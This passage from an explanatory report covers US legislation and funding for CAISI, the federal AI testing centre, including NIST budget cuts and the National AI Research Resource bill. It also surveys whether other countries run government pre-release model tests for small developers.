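The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would write CAISI into law, so that a future administration couldn't close it without Congress, and would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, a California Republican, called his bill's figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He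 also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. If the cap stays, CAISI might not be able to hire many more testers even with more money.

An authorisation only permits spending, and a separate appropriations bill must provide the money. In slides from June, NIST (2026) set out a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The stated aims were faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI abroad and dominance over foreign competitors. More staff could allow more tests, but nothing in those aims suggests that small developers would get them.

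CAISI would also be growing while its parent agency, NIST, was shrinking. The House Appropriations Committee's spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), left committee on 15 May. It would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. In an April letter published by ARI (2026), some House members had called on Congress to increase NIST's AI funding, which stood at $55 million including CAISI's share.

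In late November, Congress was still negotiating funding levels for 2027, and the government was running on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

Academic labs might get more direct help from another bill that the Science Committee approved 29–0 on the same day. It would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a 2024 pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. A lab could use the computing power to run its own tests in Inspect. The committee also backed a voluntary NIST programme for tracking flaws in AI systems, which could help small developers learn from problems that others have found.

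### Schemes in other countries

A search for similar schemes in Singapore, South Korea, Japan and France found no published results from government pre-release tests of a small or domestic developer's model. Singapore and Japan belong to the international network of institutes that Scale's customers were supposed to be able to share results with, but this doesn't show that either country tests models for small developers. Institutes may also have tested models without announcing it, as the British and American ones often do.

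Broader evidence suggests that a well-developed scheme is unlikely to exist elsewhere. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation or in checking whether developers comply. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for an area that included data governance, supply-chain security and open-source AI.

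They recommend that countries share evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies. A well-documented case of a university or startup taking its model through a government test would be especially useful to a small developer in Seoul or Singapore, since no institute has yet published one.
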